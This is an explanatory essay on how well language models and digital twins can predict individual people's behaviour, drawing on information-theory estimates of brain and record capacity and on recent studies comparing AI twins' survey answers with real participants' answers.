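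Writing steps one after another is slow, which matters if Alice needs her answer before Bob acts. Researchers have studied two additions that keep more of the work parallel. Padding appends blank tokens to the text so the model can work on more parts of a problem at once. Looping runs the same layers repeatedly, which *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) describes as refining the model's internal lists over several rounds. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with polynomial padding, looped a number of times that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that parallel machines can solve quickly. Chain of thought can probably also solve problems in P that lie outside NC, but Alice would have to wait for a long series of steps.

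### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Bob's evening of sums also creates a problem for a model trained on his letters, because the letters may contain his conclusion without the working. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post about language models trained to predict internet text. A person may take hours to write a passage, but the model has to predict each token with only one consecutive step per layer. Yudkowsky argues more generally that predicting what a particular person will write can require more ability than the person needed to write it.

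His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. To write the line "1591, 37, 43", the author picked 37 and 43, multiplied them and put the product first. A predictor that has read "1591" has to factor it to be sure of what comes next. If the primes had come first, the predictor would only have needed to multiply. With primes as long as those used in a time-lock puzzle, a computer can still multiply them easily, but factoring the product is impractical.

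In this example, even a perfect emulation of the author's brain would help only if it started from the state in which the author had already chosen the primes. Recovering that state from the text alone is as hard as factoring the number.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people. If someone asks you to make up nonsense words, you can say anything. A mind that had read your entire social media history and could assign a 20% chance to the exact word you invented next would have to know a great deal about you. An actress who could predict which mistakes you were going to make would not have to be as error-prone as you. He didn't claim that language models could do either.

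### A predictor can be poor at factoring and good on average

Developers usually train language models to reduce the log loss. If a model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ q bits. Suppose each outcome x has a true probability p(x) and the model gives it q(x). The average loss is then

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the loss of a forecaster who gives the exact probabilities p. The divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), is the extra loss from giving q instead. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

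The entropy is 0.72 bits for the woman who drinks tea on 80% of mornings. A forecaster who gives tea a 90% chance has a divergence of 0.06 bits and an average loss of 0.79 bits. One who gives it a 50% chance has a divergence of 0.28 bits and an average loss of 1 bit. A forecaster who is certain of tea has an infinite loss the first time the woman drinks coffee.

In the list of primes, the product determines what follows if the smaller prime always comes first, so the entropy is zero. All of a predictor's loss is therefore divergence, caused by a lack of computing rather than a lack of information. After "1591", a predictor that cannot factor might assign equal probability to the 12 primes below the square root, for a loss of 3.6 bits. If both primes had 300 digits, it would lose nearly 1,000 bits on the smaller one and could then find the other by division.

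That loss barely affects the average if such lines are rare. Suppose a model's loss is 5 bits per word on ordinary text, and a million words include one line with 300-digit primes. The failure to factor adds about 0.02% to the total loss. A model can therefore predict text extremely well without being able to factor large numbers.

The same arithmetic applies if Alice wants to predict whether Bob will agree to a contract. Suppose Bob's correspondence runs to 10,000 words, one of which is his "yes" to the contract. A model that gave that "yes" only a 1% chance would have a loss of 6.6 bits on that word, out of a total loss of about 50,000 bits. A low average loss on Bob's letters is therefore very weak evidence that the model can predict his decision.

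Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the comparison a type error, arguing that brains also try to predict what their senses will receive, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires saying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think a model trained on human text can never gain abilities beyond those of the writers. His examples are enough to answer them, since better factoring would always reduce the loss on the list of primes. The examples don't show that any real model will reach that level of ability, or that Alice needs such a model to make a useful forecast.

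### Most of the brain may not matter

In other ways a predictor's task is much easier than the brain's. Bob's brain keeps him breathing, balances him on a bicycle and turns the light entering his eyes into a view of the room. A model that predicts what he types doesn't have to do any of this. On Block's figures, Bob's 50 replies in an hour contain at most about 2,500 bits, whereas an emulation of his brain needs petabytes, or roughly 10¹⁶ bits.

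This comparison exaggerates the saving. The 2,500 bits come from a single conversation, but the model has to handle every conversation Bob might have. If someone asks what his grandmother's kitchen smelled like, the answer depends on a memory that may not have affected anything he typed before. The model can leave out whatever never affects his answers. Where only the combined effect of many parts matters, it can use a summary, such as the average activity of many neurons. Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail the model would still need.

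How much detail a model has to keep about a person also depends on the questions it must answer. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepts that people can predict things without simulating them, but adds that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more the predictor has to resemble a simulation. This is plausible as a rule of thumb. Predicting which train Bob usually takes doesn't require a model of his beliefs and grudges. Predicting his side of a long argument with his sister may require one, though it could still be far simpler than his neurons.

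### One model, many characters

A language model trained on the internet has to predict millions of writers with the same parameters. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls such a model a "simulator", and Scott Alexander discusses the idea in *Janus' Simulators*. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model continues from the extended text. Repeating this can produce a conversation in the voice of a physicist, a detective in a novel or a polite assistant, depending on how the text began. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like objects that obey them. A character may have goals or make mistakes that the model as a whole does not share.

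The model has learned how text tends to continue, so its characters are simulations, not emulations. Janus does not claim that it contains a detailed copy of each writer's brain. Yudkowsky ends his post by calling these models predictors, not simulators. One reader pointed out that "predictor" describes the task developers train the models to do and does not settle what happens inside them. Developers also now follow text prediction with other kinds of training, which can make one character, such as the assistant, much more likely to appear.

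On the simulator view, a model of Bob needs less capacity because its characters can share what it learns about English, train timetables and ordinary human motives, rather than each needing a separate copy. The model also needs whatever information distinguishes Bob from other people, which Alice might supply in the text she gives it or train into the parameters.

Keeping a character accurate over a long text is harder than predicting the next word. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post summarises an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each token a model generates may take the text a little further from anything a human would have written. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including its own mistakes. If it writes that Bob has quarrelled with his sister when he hasn't, its later predictions will be based on that false quarrel. Others replied that people also make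 mistakes as they write and go back to correct them, and that a model can be made to check its work. But checking only helps if something in the text or the parameters reveals the mistake, which may not happen if quarrelling with his sister would be in character for Bob.

A short description is enough to pick out a character, but only if the model already contains that character. It takes 33 bits to give each of eight billion people a different number. If the model has learned a great deal about a famous novelist, her name may be enough to produce a good imitation of her. But the name of someone who has never published anything will produce a character that the model has put together from other people.

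## Do a person's records determine how they will behave?

If Bob's name wasn't in a language model's training data, Alice has to give the model information about him. She can't map his synapses without killing him, but she may have his letters, his bank statements, his phone and forty years of other records. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. It is less clear whether a lifetime of records also holds too little, or whether Alice needs to know the state of Bob's brain to predict his behavior.

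### An information budget

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. For example, an advanced typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Their estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

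Forty years of behaviour at 10 bits a second, 16 hours a day, come to about 8.4 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That estimate is high because it assumes that Bob keeps up an expert's pace all day and that somebody records everything. If he instead left 2,000 written words a day, at 5 bits a word, they would total about 18 megabytes.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have, which limits how much information the brain can store in it. A nerve fibre sometimes makes two contacts with the same branch of another neuron. Both contacts have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The team compared 17 such pairs from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, by measuring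 the spine head, a small bulb on the receiving side whose size closely follows the synapse's strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8%, while sizes overall varied 60-fold. At that precision, a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, equivalent to 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26).

With 10¹⁴ synapses, a human brain would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 56,000 times the 8.4 billion bits allowed for forty years of behaviour. The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse is weak evidence about people because it comes from seventeen pairs of rat synapses, but even at one bit per synapse, the brain would hold 12,000 times as much as the record. The record therefore cannot determine the strength of every synapse. It can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 8.4 billion brains, and the number of possible brains is 2 to a power 56,000 times as large, so huge numbers of different brains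 would have left exactly the same record.

The number of bits in a record can be a misleading measure of how much it reveals about Bob, though. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second (New York Times, 2024). A camera on Bob's glasses would collect 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits over the same forty years, nine times the total for his synapses, but most of them would describe surroundings such as pavements and wallpaper. *Behavior cloning for alignment and immortality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes collecting first-person video on a large scale to train models that imitate people. A commenter objected that most video contains so little information that a text description could replace it. One advantage of video over letters is that it shows what Bob saw before he acted.

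By contrast, the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out information that Alice might want. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing the same key slightly harder adds nothing to the rate, because it doesn't change the text. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by Case Western Reserve University (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. If Bob waits ten minutes before typing "yes", the pause doesn't change the text, but Alice may infer from it that he is reluctant.

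### How much of the brain's information matters

Zheng and Meister call the synapse total a vast overestimate of what a brain has to store. They get a lower figure by adding the information in the genome to the information a person could learn. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. A person who learned at 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The total is less than 5 gigabytes. Bob's forty years of behaviour contain only a quarter to a fifth of that.

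The lower figure assumes that the brain never learns more than 10 bits a second from the senses. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed some of the wiring in the kittens' visual cortex, but only narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40, which amounts to about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)).

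*How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who interprets the mismatch differently. He notes that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, and infers that the brain must learn a great deal from raw perception, which supplies some 10⁵ constraints a second. On that view, a lifetime of learning could occupy most of the synapses. Gwern responds that people all perceive much the same world, so most of what they learn this way would not distinguish one person from another.

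Zheng and Meister's count also omits random variation in how the brain develops. Identical twins have nearly the same genome and may grow up in the same home, but their neurons connect differently. Such random differences could account for many of the 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Some probably affect temperament, while others may not affect Bob's behavior at all.

Behaviour also cannot draw on everything a synapse could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) distinguishes the number of states a synapse can be in from the information that a network can store and safely retrieve. The network can use only information that alters its own activity, even though an observer who inspected each synapse directly could read all of its bits. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, researchers widely believe,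 but have not proved, that one common type of memory network stores at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, doubts that synapses hold lasting memories. One reason is that the hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Cook speculates that cells store memories in the machinery that controls their genes. If so, the figure of 4.7 bits per synapse doesn't measure the brain's capacity for lasting memories, and a map of Bob's synapses could miss his memories. His letters would be just as useful, since they reflect what he remembers wherever his brain stores it.

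### How far Bob is from an average person

In an essay, Gwern asks how many more bits it would take to turn a model of an average human brain into a model of one particular person. In information theory, this is the length of the shortest program that outputs the person's model when given the average model as input. That program could be far shorter than one that has to build the person's model from scratch.

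A person's genome takes much less space to store as a list of differences from a reference genome. A complete genome takes up about a gigabyte, but a person differs from the reference at only about 5 million small sites and 2,500 larger ones. One method stores these differences in 125 megabytes, and better encoding might need only a few. People also share much of their knowledge. Gwern cites an estimate that knowing a language takes about 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it for the meanings of words. Bob shares most of that with every other English speaker, and a language model already contains it.

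The essay bases its estimate of how much a person learns on the work of the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 measured how much people retained from reading and from looking at pictures. He put the net gain over 70 years at about 1.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 175 megabytes. That is a sixth of the budget for forty years of behaviour, and much of it must be common knowledge, so the comparison now shows a surplus instead of the initial shortage of 56,000 to one.

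A surplus of bits is no guarantee that they are the right ones. When Bob tells the story of his wedding for the twentieth time, he adds to the record and tells Alice almost nothing new. Let S be the full state of Bob and his surroundings, R his records and Y his next choice. Someone who knew S would still face some uncertainty about the choice, H(Y|S), because of noise. Alice, who has only R, faces H(Y|R). If the records have no bearing on the choice except through what they reveal about S, the price of having records instead of a perfect scan is

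H(Y|R) − H(Y|S)

For a choice between two options, the information missing from the records is never more than one bit. Suppose that a perfect scan would put Bob's chance of signing a contract at either 95% or 5%, and that his records leave these two cases equally likely. The uncertainty about his choice is then 0.29 bits given the scan, H(Y|S), and 1 bit given the records, H(Y|R), so Alice lacks 0.71 bits. A single text message to his sister ("I'm signing on Friday") might supply them, even if a gigabyte of other records does not.

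Gwern ranks records by what they cost and how much they predict. An intelligence test and a personality questionnaire yield at most about 100 bits for up to $100, and they predict many things about a person's life. A genome is much larger but predicts less than its size suggests. Across thousands of traits in twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the variance on average, and the common variants that cheap tests cover account for about 15%. Even if Alice could use the full half, the remaining standard deviation in a trait would be 71% of the original, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. With the 15%, it would be 92%. These figures are for traits, such as how cautious Bob is, which are only indirectly related to whether he will sign.

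### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob will lend his sister £5,000. She has records of earlier requests and two models of him. Model A predicts that he will lend only to family. Model B predicts that he will lend any sum below £500 to anyone.

| Request | Bob's answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother asks for £50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sister asks for £200 | yes | yes | yes |
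| Neighbour asks for £2,000 | no | no | no |
| Colleague asks for £3,000 | no | no | no |
| Sister asks for £5,000 | not yet known | yes | no |

Both models fit the records perfectly but give opposite forecasts. Statisticians would say the data do not identify the model. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose three in four people with records like Bob's follow model A and the rest follow model B. Both models give every recorded answer the same probability, so the odds stay at three to one even after a thousand more small loans to his family. A single loan of £50 to a stranger would show which model Bob follows.

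The number of rival models can be enormous. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each request, there are 1,024 kinds of request. Records that cover 300 of them leave 724 open, so 2⁷²⁴ different rules fit everything Bob has done. Most of these rules are absurd, and Alice can discard them only because she knows what people are generally like.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings of neurons are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. Alice could similarly ask Bob a question for which models A and B predict different answers.

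### When the data are enough but the fitting is too hard

Even when records single out one model, finding it may take too long. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with only three units. Two units each take a weighted sum of the inputs and output 1 if it passes a threshold, and the third combines their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every list would mean that P equals NP. But their theorem only covers learners that must use this network, and a larger network may be easy to fit to the same examples.

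In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if certain codes are secure, no efficient method can learn some fairly simple classes of rule well enough to predict even slightly better than guessing, whatever kind of model it uses.

The idea behind the proof also works for a person with a laptop. Suppose Bob publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key secret. Whenever he receives an encrypted number, he decrypts it and answers "yes" if it is odd and "no" if it is even. Alice has a million of these encrypted numbers with his answers. She could have made such examples herself by choosing numbers and encrypting them with the public key, so his answers don't help her break the code. A method that learned to predict his next answer from them would also break the code. In many such systems the public key mathematically determines the secret one, so Alice has all the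 information she needs about Bob's rule but still can't compute what he will say.

Developers nevertheless train very large networks successfully. The theorems concern the worst case, and ordinary letters are very different from a deliberately encrypted list. Training also only has to find good weights, not the best possible ones. Gwern's essay mentions a suggestion that large networks are easier to train than small ones because the extra parameters make the search smoother and provide more routes to a good solution. Theorists have proved that standard training makes some extremely wide networks fit their training data perfectly, but no one has fully explained why networks in practical use do so well on new data.

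Many different settings of Alice's network would fit Bob's letters. Which one training finds depends partly on the network's design and its random starting values, so Alice could easily fit the letters and still end up with either model A or model B.

### Rebuilding a person from records

The best argument that Alice could reconstruct Bob from his letters rests on how much she can know about him before reading any of them. A model trained on the writing of millions of people gives her a strong prior, meaning a set of probabilities for what someone like Bob would do. Human traits are also correlated, so one fact about Bob changes the odds of many others.

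Well-chosen questions can then rule out most of the remaining possibilities. Suppose that the prior leaves a million plausible versions of Bob and that each yes-or-no question divides the remaining versions in half. Twenty correct answers would single out one version. If Bob gave the wrong answer one time in five, at random, each answer would provide only 0.28 bits of information, and Alice would need at least about 72 questions, which Bob could still answer in an afternoon. The calculation assumes that one of the million versions is close to the real Bob and that Alice can find questions that divide the versions evenly, which she may not be able to do.

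In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe a practical method of this kind. They write a book-length prompt about a living person for a language model, starting with the most predictive facts, and revise it repeatedly using that person's feedback. They say that this gives a "relatively good model". The feedback is a limited check, because the person can say that an answer sounds like them without knowing what they would do in that situation.

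*Guardian Angel* (2025), another essay from Gwern's site, proposes a model that serves a single user and updates its parameters as that person works. It would also use active learning, choosing the questions whose answers would teach it most about the user. The essay partly attributes chatbots' disappointing results to fixed parameters and passively collected data. The proposal is a plan, and the essay lists its confidence as "possible".

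The case against reconstructing Bob from his records is that some facts about him never affected anything he did. He may remember where his grandfather hid a key, but nobody has ever asked him. He might run into a burning building or he might freeze, but he has never seen one burn. Even all of his correspondence can't distinguish between these possibilities if nothing in it depended on them. Asking Bob helps with the key if he is willing to answer, but it helps less with the fire because he may not know what he would do.

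Gwern argues that influences which matter leave visible effects. If abusive parents left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the record will show that they had none, and nobody needs to recover the forgotten abuse. This works for prediction only while circumstances stay the same. A man may have had no relationships because he is afraid of them, because he spent twenty years nursing his mother, or because he prefers to live alone. His records could look much the same in each case, but if his mother dies and a friend invites him to dinner, the forecast depends on which reason was true.

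If the person has died, Alice can't ask any more questions. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to rebuild an early member of the effective altruism movement from what he left behind. The team had 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, photographs, recordings and his mother's memories, but only two long videos. The material totaled 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a word carries 5 bits, that is only about 1.4 megabytes of information.

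The team first considered a chatbot, then decided to build an agent, a program that pursues goals rather than only replying. They told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to play Kiriluk, corrected it many times, and added a long-term memory that keeps every conversation. They also added goals and "free will", and Claude Code designed much of the resulting structure. Some of what the agent does therefore comes from its builders and their software, and it would be hard to separate that part from Kiriluk's own character. His mother can say whether the agent is right about his childhood, but no one can check how he would have answered a question he never faced.

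## How well do present AI models predict individual people?

Unlike Igor Kiriluk, living people can answer new questions, so researchers can compare their answers with a model's predictions. Several teams have done this with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and told to answer as that person would. To judge their results, we need to know how well the best possible predictor could have done.

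### The reliability ceiling

People often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, so even an excellent predictor will miss some of their answers. The reliability ceiling is the best expected score a predictor can achieve.

Psychologists treat each answer as the sum of a stable part and noise. The reliability of a set of answers is the share of their variance that comes from the stable part. Researchers usually estimate it by asking people the same questions twice and correlating the two sets of answers. If people's answers have reliability r_people and a model's have r_model, the highest attainable correlation between them is

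r_max = √(r_people × r_model)

The square root appears because a correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Noise increases both standard deviations but doesn't change the covariance if the model's noise is uncorrelated with the person's.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed 49 survey questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. With the average answer to each question subtracted, people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.61. A model's predictions could correlate with these answers at up to √0.61 = 0.78, because they need not vary randomly as people's answers do. A good enough model could therefore predict people better than their own previous answers do.

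When questions have a few fixed options, researchers often report a model's accuracy and divide it by how often people give the same answer when asked again. Suppose Bob answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If a model matches 68 of his original answers, its accuracy is 68%, or 85% after dividing by Bob's 80% consistency.

That percentage can mislead, because self-agreement is not an upper limit on accuracy. The woman who drinks tea on 80% of mornings makes the same choice on any two mornings only 68% of the time. A forecaster who always predicts tea is right 80% of the time and so scores 118%. Self-agreement can also overstate how stable people's opinions are, since some may remember and repeat their first answers.

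### Twins built from 500 answers

Several recent tests use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues created for building digital twins (*Database Report*, 2025). It contains answers from 2,058 people in the United States to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The team preregistered the studies, recording its plans and measures before collecting data. The studies measured 164 outcomes in total, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or how they felt about employers using algorithms to hire. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person.

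Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If Bob picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin picks 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range, so the accuracy is 0.83. A separate correlation across people, calculated for each outcome, shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the predictor knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
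|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts (GPT-4.1) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers (GPT-4.1) | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers get an accuracy of 0.629, which makes the other accuracies look better than they are. Giving the model over 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and the difference from the demographic version could be due to chance. The abstract of the final version, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 and reprinted by The Living Library, describes the twins as "only modestly more accurate" than the generic model.

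The correlation improved more, but it is still low. Suppose Alice wants to predict which of two people is more willing to share an article. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, she would order the pair correctly about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.20 and about 79% of the time with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The true ceiling on the correlation for these 164 outcomes is unknown, because participants answered each question only once.

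Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full data might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins with the full data show which person feels less in control.

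### Five ways the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins stayed too close to the generic model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the generic model's by 17.5% of the scale and from the person's by 25.2%. Even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match.

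The twins also stereotyped people. Their answers were even closer to those of the demographic version, with an average gap of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a press release about the study, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, a third distortion that the researchers call representation bias.

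The twins also had ideological biases. They were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected facts that people didn't know and tended to be the ones a careful reasoner would give.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same problem with other models. They were studying construct validity, which is whether a test measures the trait or ability it is supposed to measure. One task shows a number that usually sways people's guesses, then asks how many African countries there are. Three models gave the correct number, 54, in at least 93% of cases. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but the twins from five models refused it between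 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 known biases in human judgement.

To predict Bob, a model has to expect mistakes like these, and knowing more facts won't necessarily help. Peng and colleagues also found that success on famous experiments can be misleading. Their twins strongly tended to stick with a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency. The researchers suspect the model had read about the classic result.

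### Twins built from interviews

An earlier study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these results. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the paper reported that models given the interviews predicted the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own second answers did.

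The team later repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, and published the raw accuracies. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. Given the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of their answers, or 87% of self-agreement. Adding their answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%, or 92% of self-agreement. But predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would match 59.3%, or 75% of self-agreement. A model given only demographics matched 60.4%.

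A more informative comparison uses always guessing the most common answer as the baseline. Self-agreement is 20.2 percentage points above that baseline. Predictions based on the interviews closed half of this gap, and predictions based on both the interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds of it. These predictions reflect real information about individuals, but much less than "92% as accurate" suggests.

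The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different measures. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper calculated correlations across questions for each person, while their own study calculated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone supports free school meals and opposes higher parking charges. A model that predicts these majority answers for Bob gets a high correlation across questions even if it has no information about him. Zhang and Ma also found that correlations across a person's questions were consistently higher than correlations across people, most of which were below 0.30 on their judgement tasks.

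The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues asked about subjects such as politics, religion and family that were likely to come up in the interviews. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about new material that the digital twins had no directly relevant information about.

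Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations of 200 participants were too generic. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were closer to the generic model. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the interviews, the newer model or the choice of questions, and outsiders cannot check the interviews because they are private. Three members of Park's team have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

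Twins can also do fairly well when they are built from data collected for other purposes. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for decades, and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. The accuracy is only four percentage points higher than in the 19 new studies, but the correlation is three times as high. One likely reason is that the test questions came from the same survey as the data, so many of them probably resembled questions whose answers the model already had.

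### How people differ from the average answer

Ahn and colleagues examined how much of the twins' apparent success came from predicting what people in general would say. Using four public datasets, they subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then measured how well the remaining deviations matched.

The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations. The lowest figure came from the largest dataset, which covers more than 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments. To get it, the researchers tested the model on 55,751 people from experiments it had not seen in training.

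In all four datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison somewhat favours the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question. The first person to ask a question has no such average and may still find a language model useful.

The same analysis explains why two papers about the same twins reached different conclusions. Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89.0%, while predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%. Peng and colleagues used a correlation across people, which predicting the same answer for everyone cannot raise, and found that the twins' predictions barely distinguished one person from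 another.

Ahn and colleagues also divided the stable part of people's deviations into general tendencies and reactions to particular questions. Bob would show a general tendency, for example, if he rated nearly everything a little higher than other people do, and particular reactions if he liked opera more than most people and camping less. General tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, and particular reactions accounted for 54.8%. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendencies and a tenth of the particular reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the particular reactions.

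Groups are much easier to predict than individuals, because individual deviations largely cancel out in an average. A 2026 study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar suggests that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well, according to Steve Bickley of the QUT School of Economics and Finance. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the simulated effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.92, though the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A model could predict group results well and still provide almost no information about a specific person.

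### Computing, data or noise?

The Twin-2K-500 figures show roughly how much of what the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, missed another method could predict. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that gives each fact about a person a weight. It used the same records as GPT-4.1-mini but also learned from other participants' answers to the question. The regression predicted 15.4% of the variance in people's deviations, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

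| Share of the variance in deviations | What it consists of | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | What the language model predicted | Already recovered |
| 10.1% | What the regression added | Other people's answers to the same question |
| 45.8% | Stable differences that neither predicted | Better data about the person, a better model, or both |
| 38.8% | Noise, which changed between the two surveys | Perhaps knowledge of the person's current state |

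The division in the table is based on the assumption that the regression captured everything the language model did, which may not be true. The division would also be different for other questions and models. But at least some of the failure was not due to a lack of computing power, because the regression did nearly three times as well as the language model with far less computing power. That part was not due to a lack of representational capacity either, because even a model as simple as the regression could represent the relationship.

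Other comparisons suggest that computing power is not the main problem. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. On the General Social Survey, decision trees trained on other participants' answers were 72.6% accurate, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 given interviews and survey answers. The 2024 analysis used the older GPT-4o and reached 85% of self-agreement from the interviews, compared with 87% for Opus. These two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because the set of questions may have changed.

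Some evidence suggests that a stronger model helps. Given the same interviews and survey answers, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0%, 3.8 percentage points below Opus. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that letting models reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. In the 19 studies, written reasoning didn't improve the results. The models differ in training as well as size, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of size alone.

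More personal data improves predictions, but with rapidly diminishing returns. In the 19 studies, 14 demographic facts let the model predict 2.2% of the variance in deviations, and the full set of over 500 answers raised this only to 4.4%. A summary one-tenth as long worked about as well as the full set. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found diminishing returns once their twins had about three-quarters of the available information.

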